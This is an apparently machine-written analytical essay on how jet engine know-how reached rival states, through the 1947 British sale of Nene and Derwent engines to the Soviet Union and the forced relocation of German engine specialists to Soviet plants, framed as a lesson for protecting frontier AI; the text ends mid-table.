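# Which aviation and jet engine secrets leaked to rivals, through what channels, and what this suggests about keeping frontier AI from rival states

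## What does a country need to know to build a jet engine?

A jet engine burns fuel in compressed air and pushes an aircraft forward by expelling the hot gas backward. Engineers in Britain and Germany built the first ones around the start of the Second World War, and since the 1940s the technology has reached rival states by many routes. Governments have sold engines and licensed other countries to make them. Armies have captured engines and the people who designed them. Spies, and later hackers, have taken drawings and data. Yet only a handful of countries can build a modern jet engine on their own, according to *Powering Proliferation*, a study by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues for the Washington think tank CSIS.

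AI developers now face a similar problem. Governments want to keep the strongest AI systems, and the means of making them, from rival states, and aviation has some eighty years of experience guarding technology of military value. But copying an AI model's files gives a rival a working model, if it has enough chips to run it, whereas a rival with an engine's drawings still has to build the engine. How much the aviation record can teach about AI therefore depends partly on what those drawings leave out.

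### How the engine works

Air enters at the front and meets the compressor, a series of rows of small blades, each of which raises the pressure a little. In the combustor, fuel burns in this compressed air. NASA's *Turbojet Engine*, a teaching page, gives the usual proportion as 2 pounds of fuel to 100 pounds of air, so nearly all of the exhaust is air. The hot gas then blows through the turbine, which works like a windmill: the gas spins the turbine's blades, and a shaft carries that power forward to turn the compressor. The energy that remains speeds the gas out through a nozzle at the back. The thrust follows from a short formula:

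thrust = mass of air per second × (exhaust speed − flight speed)

An engine can gain thrust by taking in more air, which makes it bigger and heavier, or by throwing the air out faster, which a hotter turbine makes possible. In an idealised engine standing on a runway, suppose the compressor heats the air from 27°C to about 480°C as it squeezes it. The turbine draws the power for this from the hot gas, cooling it by roughly the same 450 degrees. Gas that reaches the turbine at 930°C comes out at 480°C and can leave the nozzle at about 740 metres per second. Gas that reaches it at 1,480°C comes out at 1,030°C and can leave the nozzle at about 1,100 metres per second, so the same airflow gives about 50% more thrust from an engine of much the same size. Real engines lose part of this gain, but it is large enough that RAND's *Military Jet Engine Acquisition*, a 2002 study of engine costs, treats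 the temperature at the first spinning row of turbine blades as a good indicator of an engine's level of technology.

Most early jet engines were turbojets, in which all the air passes through a core made up of the compressor, combustor and turbine. Most modern ones are turbofans, which have a fan at the front that sends some of the air around the core. This saves fuel because the energy needed to accelerate air grows with the square of its speed, while thrust grows only in proportion to speed. Moving four times the air at half the speed therefore gives twice the thrust for the same energy. In airliner engines, 80 to 90 percent of the fan's air bypasses the core, according to the National Academies' *Aircraft Gas Turbine Engines* (2016). Bypassing that much air takes a wide engine, which a supersonic fighter cannot carry. RAND reports that fighter engines typically send 0.3 to 0.8 parts of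 air around the core for each part through it, so they depend heavily on a very hot core.

### Blades in gas hotter than their melting point

Turbine blades are made of superalloys, nickel-based metals that stay strong when very hot. Langston's *A Singular Sensation*, a 2025 history of blade casting, gives their melting range as about 1,200 to 1,370°C, while the gas in a modern high-performance engine can exceed 1,650°C. The Foundry Trade Journal's *Flying High* reports that the Rolls-Royce blade foundry in Derby aims to keep the metal below 1,050°C in a gas stream of around 1,600°C. Engineers cool the blade by sending cooler air from the compressor through passages inside it and out of small holes, where the air forms a protective film. A thin ceramic coating adds insulation.

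The National Academies report that 20 to 30 percent of an engine's core air goes to cooling and purging the hot parts. The engine recovers only part of the work of compressing that air. Dust blocks the cooling holes, so designers make them larger than good cooling alone would require.

Turbine blades must withstand a strong outward pull as well as heat. A blade turns some 10,000 times a minute, and Paul Withey of Rolls-Royce compared the load on its root to a bus hanging from it. Hot metal slowly stretches under such a load, a process called creep, and it stretches faster the hotter it gets. Small cracks also grow, and each start and stop of the engine strains the parts again. RAND found that the combustor and turbine, the hot section, often have half the design life of the colder parts. A country with weaker blades must either run its engines cooler and lose thrust or run them hot and overhaul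 them far more often. According to the chapter *Single-crystal superalloys for blade applications* in the standard textbook *The Superalloys* (2006), the best makers expect a row of blades in a large airliner engine to last at least three years at nine hours a day, or roughly 10,000 hours, while each blade draws about 500 kilowatts from the gas.

Much of that endurance comes from the way a foundry freezes the metal. An ordinary casting is a mass of small crystals, or grains, and creep, cracks and corrosion tend to begin at the boundaries between them. In the late 1960s the American engine maker Pratt & Whitney set out to cast each blade as one crystal. The mould stands on a water-cooled plate, so the metal freezes from the bottom upward. Many columns of crystal start at the plate, but only the fastest-growing one gets through a narrow corkscrew passage into the blade. Langston reports that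 single-crystal blades have up to nine times the life of ordinary ones under creep and repeated heating. The method is simple to describe, but it is much harder to cast thousands of these blades with cooling passages inside.

### What a rival might obtain

A country trying to catch up could acquire the principle of the jet engine, the design of a particular engine, the materials and processes needed to build it, or the judgment of people who have tested and repaired engines for years.

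Textbooks explain how a jet engine works. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), by a panel of industry and government experts advising the Pentagon, already classed the fundamental science of jet engines as largely public.

A design is a set of drawings that gives the dimensions and tolerances of every part. It usually omits why the designers chose each shape and what they tried and dropped. A copier cannot simply recompute the missing reasoning. In 2016 the National Academies still judged computer simulations of compressors and turbines inadequate at conditions such as idle, which differ from the one engineers optimise for. Designers relied on empirical practice to trade size against efficiency, without a first-principles theory.

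Knowledge of materials and processes covers alloy recipes, casting, machining and inspection. Recipes are often public. *Aero engine test experience with CMSX-4 alloy single-crystal turbine blades*, a journal article from Rolls-Royce and the alloy maker Cannon-Muskegon, gives the alloy's rhenium content as 3 percent and describes its internal structure. But it credits the alloy's success to an engine maker, its foundries and an alloy supplier working as a team, and a reader of the article has none of the three. Even Rolls-Royce had more to learn about its own process. *Nickel based superalloys*, from the ISIS Neutron and Muon Source, a British research facility, recounts that Rolls-Royce staff went there to heat samples from their own foundry and worked out how certain surface defects formed before changing the process to prevent them.

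A country also needs judgment. RAND observes that hotter engines and new materials fail in new ways that nobody foresaw, so part of a leading firm's knowledge is what has already gone wrong. The Defense Science Board described the heart of all four industries it studied as "the detail of how to do things." Its jet engine panel identified design and development as the critical part of the technology, while its semiconductor panel identified manufacture. The jet engine panel's conclusion may be out of date, because RAND dates single-crystal blades to the 1980s, and the National Academies note that for such parts it is hard to say where the material ends and the manufacturing process begins.

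### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in people

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and copy, such as drawings, formulas or code. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who developed it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His starting point was that "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot explain how.

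Blade casting also depends on skills that are hard to write down. Workers at Derby first make a wax copy of each blade around a ceramic core, which will later leave the cooling passages. They use colour-coded spacers to keep the walls at the right thickness and platinum wires to hold things in place. Robots then dip the wax in layers of ceramic slurry, heat drives the wax out, and the empty shell becomes the mould for the metal. A manual can list these steps, but it is much harder to describe how a skilled worker joins two pieces of wax, or which faint flaw will ruin a casting several steps later.

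Rolls-Royce, one of the world's most experienced makers, was losing about a fifth of its output at the wax stage even with its own drawings. When the MTC, a British manufacturing research centre, helped it automate that stage, the yield rose from 80 percent to over 95 percent, as MTC's *Automation of wax pattern production* reports. Once engineers have built tacit knowledge into a machine and its settings, a rival can try to buy the machine or steal the settings. Not all of the skill has been automated, though. In 2026 Rolls-Royce's *Securing our sovereign aero technology* still described hand crafting wax moulds, but the page argues for British investment in the company, which therefore has reason to stress its staff's skill.

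Some knowledge, called organisational knowledge, belongs to no single worker. In *Absorptive Capacity*, a widely used paper on how firms learn, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that a firm's ability to learn lies in the "links across a mosaic of individual capabilities", including knowledge of who knows what. A recruiter who hires away one engineer gets only part of this knowledge.

Cohen and Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it, and argued that this depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Firms that do their own research make better use of outside research, and production experience helps in the same way. The theory implies that a firm that neglects a field early may later be unable to profit from publicly available knowledge. For a country, absorptive capacity covers the laboratories,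 factories, staff and experience that it needs before it can use foreign technology. The Defense Science Board listed much the same requirements in 1976: a clear goal with money behind it, competent people who will apply the technology themselves, and industries able to supply parts, instruments and machinery.

### The channels

Knowledge of engines moves between states through seven main channels, which differ in what they can carry.

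| Channel | What the recipient gets | What this can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Finished engines, often with manuals, as when Britain sold the Rolls-Royce Nene to the Soviet Union | The design of one engine, by measurement; little about processes |
| Licence | Permission to produce, usually with drawings, tools and advisers | Design and processes; judgment as far as the advisers teach it |
| Capture | Engines, papers or whole factories | Design, and some processes if the factory is intact |
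| People who move | Engineers and workers, willing or not | Judgment, and whatever else they remember |
| Publication | Papers, patents, textbooks | Principles and many alloy recipes |
| Human spying | Documents, samples and explanations from insiders | Mostly codified knowledge |
| Computer intrusion | Copies of files | Codified knowledge only, but in bulk |

The Defense Science Board ranked 17 commercial ways of transferring technology by effectiveness. Complete factories set up by the seller, joint ventures and licences with extensive teaching ranked highest. Licences without know-how, plain product sales and trade exhibits ranked lowest. The Board also judged that reverse engineering was rarely effective for discovering current technology. It called its ranking arbitrary and left out capture, spying and theft. Its members came largely from exporting companies, which stood to gain from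 the looser rules on product sales that the report recommended. Still, its panels on four very different industries ranked the channels in nearly the same order.

An earlier National Academies report on the commercial aircraft industry found that know-how spreads rapidly among established manufacturers through product sales, patents, licensing and publications. Those firms already had the absorptive capacity that the Board feared a rival would build up through a licence with teaching, so the finding is consistent with the Board's concern.

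### Three different kinds of success

Accounts of copied engines often treat a first working copy, reliable mass production and equality with the leader as one achievement.

A first working copy is an engine that runs on a test stand and perhaps flies. It proves that the copier understands the design and can make every part at least once, even if by hand and after scrapping most attempts. The date of a first flight shows only that the copier has reached this stage.

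Reliable mass production means making hundreds of engines that all last for a predictable number of hours. It can be judged by output, scrap rates and hours between overhauls. Narayanan (2024), in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development*, points out that reliability in a high-performance engine depends on materials, components, design and manufacturing processes together, so a weakness in any of them can make the engine unreliable. Even a leading manufacturer needs years to scale up. Rolls-Royce had been casting single-crystal blades since the 1980s when it began a new foundry at Rotherham in 2012, and it expected full operation only in 2017, according to Foundry Management & Technology's *Rolls-Royce Starts Up Foundry for Turbine Blades*. The planned 100,000 blades a year would supply only about 550 Trent XWB airliner engines, since each needs 182 blades in its two hottest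 turbine sections. MTDCNC's *Rolls-Royce to Expand Rotherham Turbine Facility* (2026) reports a further investment of more than £21 million, intended to double the plant's output by 2030.

Matching the leader's current product is even harder, because the leader keeps improving its engines. The know-how that comes with a purchased engine usually dates from when the engine was designed, so a buyer who needs a decade to master it ends up with an engine more than a decade old. But the leader must find each improvement unaided, while a follower can draw on leaks as well as its own work. The Defense Science Board concluded that a lagging country can narrow the gap even without active help. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become harder to imitate because they have grown more complex.

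## What did the Soviet Union gain by buying British jet engines?

In 1947 Britain shipped 55 finished jet engines to the Soviet Union without granting the right to make them. About two and a half years after the first delivery, the Soviet Union was making them in quantity, and by the end of 1950 Soviet-made copies of one type were flying against American pilots in Korea. The sale is a famous counterexample to the Defense Science Board's later ranking of plain product sales among the weakest ways to pass on technology.

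Soviet jet fighters of 1946 flew on copies of two wartime German engines that gave at most about 11 kilonewtons (2,500 pounds) of thrust. *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, by the Polish aviation writer Placha Hetman (2020), describes the Soviet designs of the time as numerous but burning so much fuel that a fighter could stay up only briefly. Soviet designer Arkhip Lyulka's TR-1 had failed. Rolls-Royce's Nene was reliable and gave about 22 kilonewtons, twice as much as the German engines. The Derwent V was a scaled-down Nene. Both had centrifugal compressors, in which one large spinning disc flings the air outward. The German engines and most later ones use axial compressors, in which rows of small blades push the air straight back. A centrifugal compressor makes the engine wide, but a copier has to reproduce only one big disc instead of hundreds of blades.

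### The order and the argument in London

Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* reports that Moscow ordered 20 engines in the spring of 1946 without any earlier inquiry. The order came with a warning that refusal would harm relations and could cut off the Soviet timber Britain needed. Clement Attlee's Labour government was short of money and had offered to sell any Royal Air Force aircraft to any country that could pay.

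Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned Attlee that Soviet factories might need only three to five years to start making copies, and he exclaimed "How mad we are!" during one discussion of the sale. He had reason to worry, since Soviet engineers were already copying the American B-29 bomber. The Air Ministry was calmer. It told Attlee that Rolls-Royce, which would earn the money from the sale, was confident it could "keep several steps ahead of any country" that bought an engine. The company was indeed working on much more powerful ones.

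The Soviet Union also asked for the right to manufacture the engines. The fullest official account is in Hansard (1953), the record of debates in the British Parliament, where A. R. W. Low, a junior minister in the Conservative government, gave the dates. In July 1946 the previous Labour government classed all jet engine manufacturing rights as secret and refused to sell them. For some months it also withheld the export licence for the engines on security grounds, but it gave way that autumn after Soviet pressure. Low was attacking political opponents, but their own earlier answers fit his account. The contracts dated from August 1946 and March 1947, and George Strauss, the Labour minister of supply, told the Commons that Rolls-Royce had received permission to sell 10 Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more the following March (Hansard, 1948). Rolls-Royce had therefore signed the first contract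 before it had permission to deliver the engines.

Labour ministers gave a simpler reason for the sale. One said in Hansard (1948) that the Nene was on the "Open" list, so refusing a licence would have gone against export policy at the time. But the list governed publication. A firm could publish a listed engine's performance but still needed a licence to export the engine, and the defence minister confirmed in Hansard (1949) that the government restricted such exports where security required. The government was therefore free to refuse, and did so for several months. The listing meant that no secrecy rule prevented the sale, but Soviet pressure and the need for trade explain more of the decision. Grain does not seem to have been part of the bargain, although MPs suspected it was. Harold Wilson, the trade minister, said in Hansard (1948) that the engines were not in the trade agreement of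 December 1947.

Britain sold the Soviet Union 25 Nene Mark I and 30 Derwent Mark V engines, according to Strauss in Hansard (1951), and governments of both parties used the same figures. Popular accounts often differ, and some give 40 Nenes. Flight International's report of the 1953 debate gives 35 Nenes, but Hansard gives 25. Deliveries began in March 1947 and ended by January 1948. In March 1948 the government stopped all exports of aero engines to the Soviet Union.

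### The visit

A Soviet delegation visited Britain from 3 to 22 December 1946. It included the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan (the "Mi" in "MiG"), the engine designer Vladimir Klimov and the metallurgist S. T. Kishkin. Placha Hetman lists seven companies they visited, including Rolls-Royce, de Havilland, Bristol and Metropolitan-Vickers. Klimov stayed until 1 February.

The delegation reported to the Soviet leadership on 10 January 1947. It praised the reliability and long life of the Nene and Derwent, the ease of repairing them, and the creep-resistant alloy Nimonic 80. It also judged German achievements far more modest than British ones, although all Soviet jet fighters then depended on German designs. The visit thus helped Soviet planners choose which technology to pursue before they had taken any engines apart. On 15 February they secretly decided to copy both engines. The first ten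 Derwents left for the Arctic port of Murmansk on 21 March. During 1947 seventeen Soviet engineers also trained at the Rolls-Royce works in Derby to maintain and repair the engines, which will have taught them things they could not learn by measuring parts.

A well-known story holds that the visitors wore soft-soled shoes on the factory floor to pick up metal shavings for analysis, but the sources for it are late. Daily Kos' *Icons of Aviation History The MiG 15*, a 2022 blog post, cites no source from the 1940s, and a car forum post, *rolls royce 100 years old today*, credits a History Channel programme. Opposition MPs who attacked the sale in exchanges between 1948 and 1953 did not use the story, though it would have helped their case. Shavings would also have been of little use, because Moscow had signed its first contract by December 1946 and Soviet laboratories would soon have whole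 turbine blades to analyse. The alloy's composition, which is all a shaving could reveal, turned out to be the easier part of the problem.

### Was there a licence?

There is strong evidence that Britain did not license the Soviet Union to build the engines, although several popular histories say it did. Air & Space Magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West* has Attlee offering a production licence in return for a promise of non-military use. Low's government wanted to embarrass Labour over the sale, and a licence would have been the most damaging fact it could reveal. Yet Low told the Commons that Labour had refused the rights, and called the idea of selling them "the greatest folly of all". Placha Hetman reports that Soviet party documents openly planned to copy the engines without buying a licence. Rolls-Royce later sought about £200 million in compensation for the copying, which would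 make no sense if it had sold the rights, and received nothing. In 1955 the Soviet Union sold Poland a licence to build its copy of the Nene.

Soviet engineers probably lacked a full set of British factory drawings, since they had to draw up their own metric plans from the engines. It is unclear whether they had any British drawings. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* says only that technical documentation came with the engines, which may mean operating and repair handbooks. Placha Hetman writes that Soviet intelligence obtained documentation, but not what it covered. Low said that drawings, manufacturing data and know-how normally stayed secret even for engines on the open list.

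### Copying the engines

Klimov's team copied the Derwent as the RD-500 and the Nene as the RD-45, naming each after the factory that was to build it. Measuring the parts, redrawing them in metric units and analysing the metals went fairly quickly. The team then had to adapt the designs to the machines and materials that Soviet factories had.

The turbine blades gave the most trouble. Nimonic 80 is a nickel-chromium alloy with small additions of titanium and aluminium. With the right heat treatment, these additions form fine particles in the metal that slow creep. Chemical analysis of a finished blade shows the proportions of the elements, but not the sequence of temperatures and times used in the heat treatment. Soviet metallurgists settled on a substitute, KhN 80T, which matched Nimonic 80's strength at high temperature but crept much faster, so the blades grew longer in service and damaged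 the turbine.

The first RD-500 ran on 31 December 1947, nine months after the first Derwents left Britain. Its fuel burned unevenly and its combustion chambers cracked. Soviet engineers had simplified the fuel system, which Placha Hetman says was partly to blame. They fixed both problems by September 1948, when the engine passed a 100-hour state test. It produced about as much thrust as the Derwents Britain had delivered and weighed only 14 kilograms more.

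The Soviet copyists had a working RD-500 within a year, but large-scale output took two and a half years. Inspectors rejected more than 30 percent of the turbine blade castings, and up to 40 percent of early engines needed individual adjustment before delivery. Building one engine took 20,000 hours of labour in 1947 and about 4,700 by March 1949. Factory No. 500 built 97 engines in 1948 and 462 in 1949, and a second plant in Kazan added about 300. Engines in service rarely lasted the official 100 hours between overhauls, compared with 125 hours for the British Derwent V, and the RD-500 still had not matched British reliability when production ended in 1950.

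Soviet planners dropped it in favour of the VK-1, an enlarged RD-45. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Russian VK-1 Jet* lists bigger combustion chambers, turbine blades and tailpipe, which let the engine handle more air. By Placha Hetman's figures, airflow rose about 10 percent, from 41 to 45 kilograms a second, and thrust rose about 19 percent, from 22.2 to 26.5 kilonewtons, so the exhaust must also have become roughly 8 or 9 percent faster. But the engine's weight rose about 20 percent, from 726 to 872 kilograms, so thrust per kilogram of engine weight hardly changed.

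The VK-1 was a bigger Nene with better metals, and Rolls-Royce had already developed the Nene into the more powerful Tay. The VK-1 is still better evidence of Soviet learning than the RD-45. Engineers who have only copied an engine's dimensions take a large risk when they change them, because they do not know which ones matter. Klimov's engineers changed the combustion chambers, the turbine and the airflow together, and the resulting engine went into mass production.

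### Imported engines and Soviet-made ones

The MiG-15 prototype first flew on 30 December 1947. Placha Hetman writes that it had an RD-45, the Soviet copy of the Rolls-Royce Nene, but an imported Nene is much more likely. Low told the Commons that the prototype of July 1948 used the Nene, and that Soviet mass production of the copy began in October 1949. The RD-500, another Soviet copy of a British engine, first ran only on the day after the MiG's flight. That date also casts doubt on Placha Hetman's claim that a rival fighter from the Lavochkin design bureau flew with an RD-500 on 8 January 1948, eight days after the engine first ran and eight months before it passed its state test.

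| Date | Event | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1947 | MiG-15 prototype first flies | Almost certainly an imported Nene |
| 31 December 1947 | Soviet copy of the Derwent first runs | RD-500 |
| 31 December 1948 | First production MiG-15 flies | RD-45, the Soviet Nene copy |
| October 1949 | MiG-15s have reached squadrons | RD-45, in quantity production |
| Early 1950 | Improved MiG-15bis enters service | VK-1 |
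| November 1950 | MiG-15s begin fighting in Korea | Soviet-made engines |

Imported Nenes let Mikoyan test the MiG-15 about a year before the first production aircraft flew. This may have been worth as much as the engine design itself, since the Soviets could develop the aircraft and set up engine production at the same time. The imports were too few to power the fleet. Britain sold 25 Nenes in all, and Smithsonian magazine reports that by 1950 Soviet factories were building more than 200 MiG-15s a month.

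In September 1951, US Senator James Kem told the Senate that the engine of a MiG captured in Korea was British-made, which the British Embassy denied, according to *Attack On Britain By U.S. Senator*, a newspaper report from the time (Papers Past). Two months later, the British air ministry said that parts from captured MiG-15s showed the engines were copies of the Nene, some of which Soviet engineers had developed for more thrust (Hansard, 1951). United Nations forces had few wrecks to inspect because most of the fighting took place over enemy territory, but every engine they examined was centrifugal and of the Nene type (Hansard, 1951). In February 1953, the ministry said that the engines had kept substantially the same diameter and used materials similar to the British ones (Hansard, 1953). If so, Soviet metallurgists had by then largely closed the gap in materials that had held back the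 RD-500, although the minister gave no detail on creep or service life.

### Korea

The MiG-15 outclassed every American fighter in Korea except the F-86 Sabre. According to Smithsonian magazine, it was 100 miles an hour faster in level flight than the F-80C, the main American jet there at first. It had been designed to intercept B-29 bombers, and *The New York Times*'s military analyst wrote that MiGs which got through the fighter screen shot down or damaged a B-29 nearly every time. The Sabre was faster than the MiG in level flight, but the MiG performed better at high altitude. American pilots still shot down more aircraft than they lost, perhaps because of better training and command.

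This performance also came from the MiG-15's light weight and its swept wings, which drew on German research. But the design would not have worked without an engine as powerful as the Nene, and the Soviet Union had no other engine that powerful in production.

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, told senators in 1951 that the Soviet engine, the VK-1, was "a very marked improvement" on the Nene that Britain had sold. He also called it "superior to any jet engine we have today" (Aviation Week, 11 June 1951). Captured parts and the VK-1's 6,000 pounds of thrust support the first claim. The second is more doubtful, because Vandenberg had an interest in securing Air Force funding, and the speed, climb and altitude he cited depend on the aircraft as well as its engine. American engine makers who knew the Nene well replied quickly. Pratt & Whitney had been building it under licence,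 so both sides in Korea had started from the same British design.

The Air Ministry's 1946 forecast proved right about Rolls-Royce. By the time copies of the Nene reached Korea, the company had moved on to the Avon, an axial engine, and Low said in 1953 that Britain had developed its engines along other lines. But the forecast compared progress in engine development, while pilots in Korea depended on the aircraft already in service. Britain had put the Nene into few of its own aircraft, and its main jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor, was no match for the MiG-15.

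### The dispute over the Avon and the Comet

American officials remembered the sale when Britain next had an engine to export. The British airline BOAC opened the world's first jet passenger service in May 1952 with the de Havilland Comet, and de Havilland planned a second version with Avon engines for 1954. The officials feared that Soviet agents would get access to an Avon through a foreign airline with lax security. Soviet propeller bombers could reach the United States only on one-way flights at the limit of their range. Jet bombers with engines like the Avon might outrun American defences and return home.

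Under the safeguards Britain proposed, no Comet would fly to or over communist territory, British technicians would do all scheduled maintenance on British territory for an engine's first 18 months, and British ships would carry spare engines to British-controlled stores. Officials also considered chaining the spares to the floor and giving an embassy official the key, but decided that this went too far. The Americans thought airlines would put profit first. They also claimed a say over the Avon under a 1949 agreement, because American help had gone into the engine.

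Both sides had money at stake. Jet airliners offered Britain a lead of several years, and the American diplomat in charge of the talks privately admitted to pressure from American aircraft makers, who had not yet flown a prototype. Churchill's cabinet unanimously rejected an American veto. It also pointed out that the Pentagon planned to supply fighters with axial engines to European air forces, even though British analysts thought those air forces were full of communist sympathisers. In *We are not concerned who the buyer is*, Engel (2000) writes that the quarrel lasted nearly two years and argues that it worsened London's view of the United States.

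Two events in 1954 made the argument over Avon exports outdated. Metal fatigue destroyed Comets in flight, and Britain grounded the fleet. Then about a dozen large new bombers flew over the May Day parade in Moscow. Western agents smuggled out photographs showing axial engines that looked far more powerful than the Comet's Avons. A ban on Avon exports would have cost Britain sales to protect a lead that the Soviet Union had largely erased by itself.

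### How much time did the sale save?

The British government estimated that the Soviet Union gained two years from the purchase. Duncan Sandys, the minister of supply, gave that figure in Hansard (1953), and Low explained that it came from officials' estimates that Britain's lead in jet engines had fallen from about five years in 1946 to three years or less in 1949. But this method attributes the whole change to the sale, as if Soviet engineers would otherwise have gained no ground on Britain in those three years. The ministers who used it also had a political interest in a large number.

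The captured engines suggest that the Soviet Union did learn from the Nene. It would hardly have copied the engine, simplified it badly, repaired the result and then built thousands if it had nothing to learn. Low asked why the Soviet Union used this engine if it had a better one. Labour politicians argued that it had gained almost nothing. One recalled in 1951 that experts at the Ministry of Supply had thought the Russians could learn nothing new from the engines. Another, speaking in 1953, cited evidence from the aircraft industry that the sale had given away no technical secrets. They may have been right about the principles, which were public.

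George Wigg, the Labour MP who had called the 1953 debate, suggested that without the Nene, Soviet engineers might have continued with German designs, with unknown results. One version of this argument held that the sale had usefully distracted them from axial engines. Low found no evidence that they had cut their axial work, and the bombers of 1954 suggest that they had not.

Those bombers are better evidence of what Soviet designers could build in 1954 than in 1949, so they do not prove, as is often claimed, that the Soviet Union never needed British engines. A closer comparison is Alexander Mikulin's AM-5, an axial turbojet and one of the first Soviet engines not derived from a German or British type. It gave about 25 kilonewtons without an afterburner, slightly more than the Nene, and was available in 1952 and completed its tests in 1953. Nene copies were in quantity production by October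 1949, so the purchase put an engine of this power into Soviet service roughly three years early.

That figure could be wrong in either direction. Without the Nene to rely on, Soviet designers might have finished their own engine sooner. But their work on British alloys and blade castings, and the factories that learned to make them, probably helped with later engines, in which case a Soviet engine would have arrived later than 1952 without the sale. The best estimate seems to be that the purchase saved two to three years in fighter engines, and that little of this advantage was left by 1954. If the MiG-15 had reached its squadrons two years later, in the autumn of 1951, Soviet pilots would have fought the first year of the air war over Korea in fighters with engines about half as powerful.

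## What did captured German engines and engineers contribute?

When the first British engines left for Murmansk in March 1947, Soviet factories were already producing two German models. Germany had built far more jet engines during the war than any other country. *Un demi-siècle d'aéronautique en France* (Lasserre, 2005), a history by former French officials and engineers, puts deliveries of the Junkers Jumo 004 at about 5,000 and production of the smaller BMW 003 at about 750. In 1945 the Allies divided up these engines, along with factories, drawings, unfinished prototypes and their designers.

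The Soviet Union moved whole German design offices and workshops by force, France hired a BMW team, and the United States recruited mostly individuals. Comparing the three cases shows roughly what engineers add to captured hardware, although the countries also differed in money, industry and need.

### What the engines alone could give

Captured engines let the Soviet Union fly jet fighters quickly. The first Soviet jet fighters, the MiG-9 and the Yak-15, both first flew on 24 April 1946 with German engines, six months before the mass deportation of German engineers. A factory in Ufa copied the Jumo 004 as the RD-10, and one in Kazan copied the BMW 003 as the RD-20.

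The Ufa factory did have expert help from Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian who had been technical director of the Junkers engine plant in Dessau. Sobolev and Khazanov recount in *Creation of the TV-2 (NK-12) Turboprop Engine* that he gave the Soviet authorities all his technical documents in May 1945 and advised officials in Moscow. He expected to go home to Vienna, but the interior ministry sent him to a camp. In the spring of 1946 it moved him to Ufa, where Vladimir Klimov, who later copied the Nene, was starting production of the RD-10. Brandner's experience proved useful there, so even this copy drew on expertise as well as hardware.

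Copying a German engine also meant copying compromises that Germany had made because it was short of metals. Junkers made the later 004's turbine blades hollow, from sheet metal, and blew cooling air through them, partly to save nickel. The engine lasted only about 25 hours. The 004 gave about 9 kilonewtons of thrust and the BMW 003 about 8, and engineers could not learn how to build an engine two or three times as powerful just by measuring either one. Junkers and BMW had begun larger engines, the Jumo 012 and BMW 018, but these existed only as drawings and a handful of prototypes. The Soviet Union relied on the people who had begun these engines to finish them.

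### The deportation of October 1946

At first the Germans worked for the Soviet Union in Germany, in design offices that the occupiers had reopened. American generals knew about this work, which broke the Allied agreement to eliminate or control German arms production. On 17 April 1946 the Soviet Council of Ministers ordered that more than 1,000 aviation specialists be moved that October to plants near Moscow and Kuibyshev (now Samara). Sobolev and Khazanov describe in *German Specialists in the USSR* how the secret police had the office heads list their most useful staff and keep the reason secret.

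Early on 22 October, soldiers and counterintelligence officers woke the people on the lists, read them the order and took them to waiting trains with their families and furniture. Some went willingly. The aviation ministry received 1,250 specialists and 2,308 relatives. Most of the engine specialists went to Experimental Plant No. 2, in a settlement outside Kuibyshev.

The 662 Germans at Plant No. 2 included 16 people with technical doctorates, 144 designers, 146 engineers and 350 workers. About 600 of them belonged to the two engine design offices, and most of the rest developed instruments. Soviet planners evidently wanted the machinists and fitters as well as the designers.

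The Soviets also took equipment, mostly from German factories, and more than 1,000 railway wagons of it reached the plant. According to the CIA's 1952 report *Soviet-German Research and Development Activities at Zavod No 2* (*zavod* is Russian for factory), German workers stripped the Junkers plants down to the gas pipes and electrical wiring. They numbered the packing boxes so that even someone with little experience could reassemble the contents.

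But it took time to turn the workers and their tools into a working laboratory. The Germans spent their first week on jobs such as repairing windows. Some then dug foundations for engine test stands in frozen ground with crowbars and shovels, and the first stands did not run until the spring of 1947. Some boxes stayed unopened until the autumn of 1951, by which time their contents had rusted.

### From the Jumo 012 to the NK-12

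The BMW group's first task at Plant No. 2 was to raise the thrust of the 003. It no longer had the German alloy for turbine blades, and a Soviet substitute shortened the engine's life. The engine could run for 100 hours at normal thrust, but at the higher thrust the blades failed within 25. The Kazan factory then took over the work and extended running time to 50 hours by improving the combustion chamber, turbine and tailpipe. The resulting engine, the RD-21, went into the MiG-9.

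The Junkers group worked on the Jumo 012. At Brandner's suggestion, it built a new combustion chamber that combined the single ring used by BMW with the separate chambers used by Junkers. It also lowered the compressor's pressure ratio from 6 to 4.5 to ease the strain on the engine. But the plant lacked the precision instruments to find out why parts vibrated or heated unevenly.

Five prototypes of the improved engine, the 012B, were ready in the summer of 1948. A bearing in one of them failed after 28 hours, and after another 25 hours inspectors found cracked turbine blades. During the official 100-hour test late that year, a turbine blade broke in the 94th hour.

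By then Klimov's copy of the Nene, which had been bought from Rolls-Royce, gave nearly the same thrust as the German 012B, and the 012B weighed one and a half times as much. Officials dropped the 012B, even though a team of several hundred people with their own machine tools had worked on it.

The Germans' lasting contribution was in turboprops, jet engines whose turbine also drives a propeller. The propeller saves fuel for the same reason a turbofan's fan does. A Soviet research institute calculated that turboprops would nearly double the range of a bomber flying at about 750 to 800 kilometres an hour, adding 2,000 to 2,500 kilometres. The ministry set the Germans to work on a turboprop and promised that they could go home once it succeeded.

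They began with the Jumo 022, a turboprop that Junkers had conceived in 1944 but never built. By 1950 it had passed its state test, and the Soviet Union renamed it the TV-2. It produced about 5,000 horsepower, but Andrei Tupolev's new Tu-95 bomber needed 12,000-horsepower engines. As a stopgap, engineers coupled two TV-2s through one gearbox. The Tu-95 first flew with these engines in November 1952. The gearbox failed its official tests in January and April 1953, but the flights went on. On 11 May the gearbox broke in the air, and the aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing the test pilot and three crew members.

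Since 1951 German and Soviet engineers had also been designing a single engine of the required power. It became the NK-12, named after the plant's director, Nikolai Kuznetsov, and it still powers the Tu-95. Sobolev and Khazanov give these figures for its development:

| | Jumo 022 | TV-2 | NK-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design began | 1944 | 1947 | 1951 |
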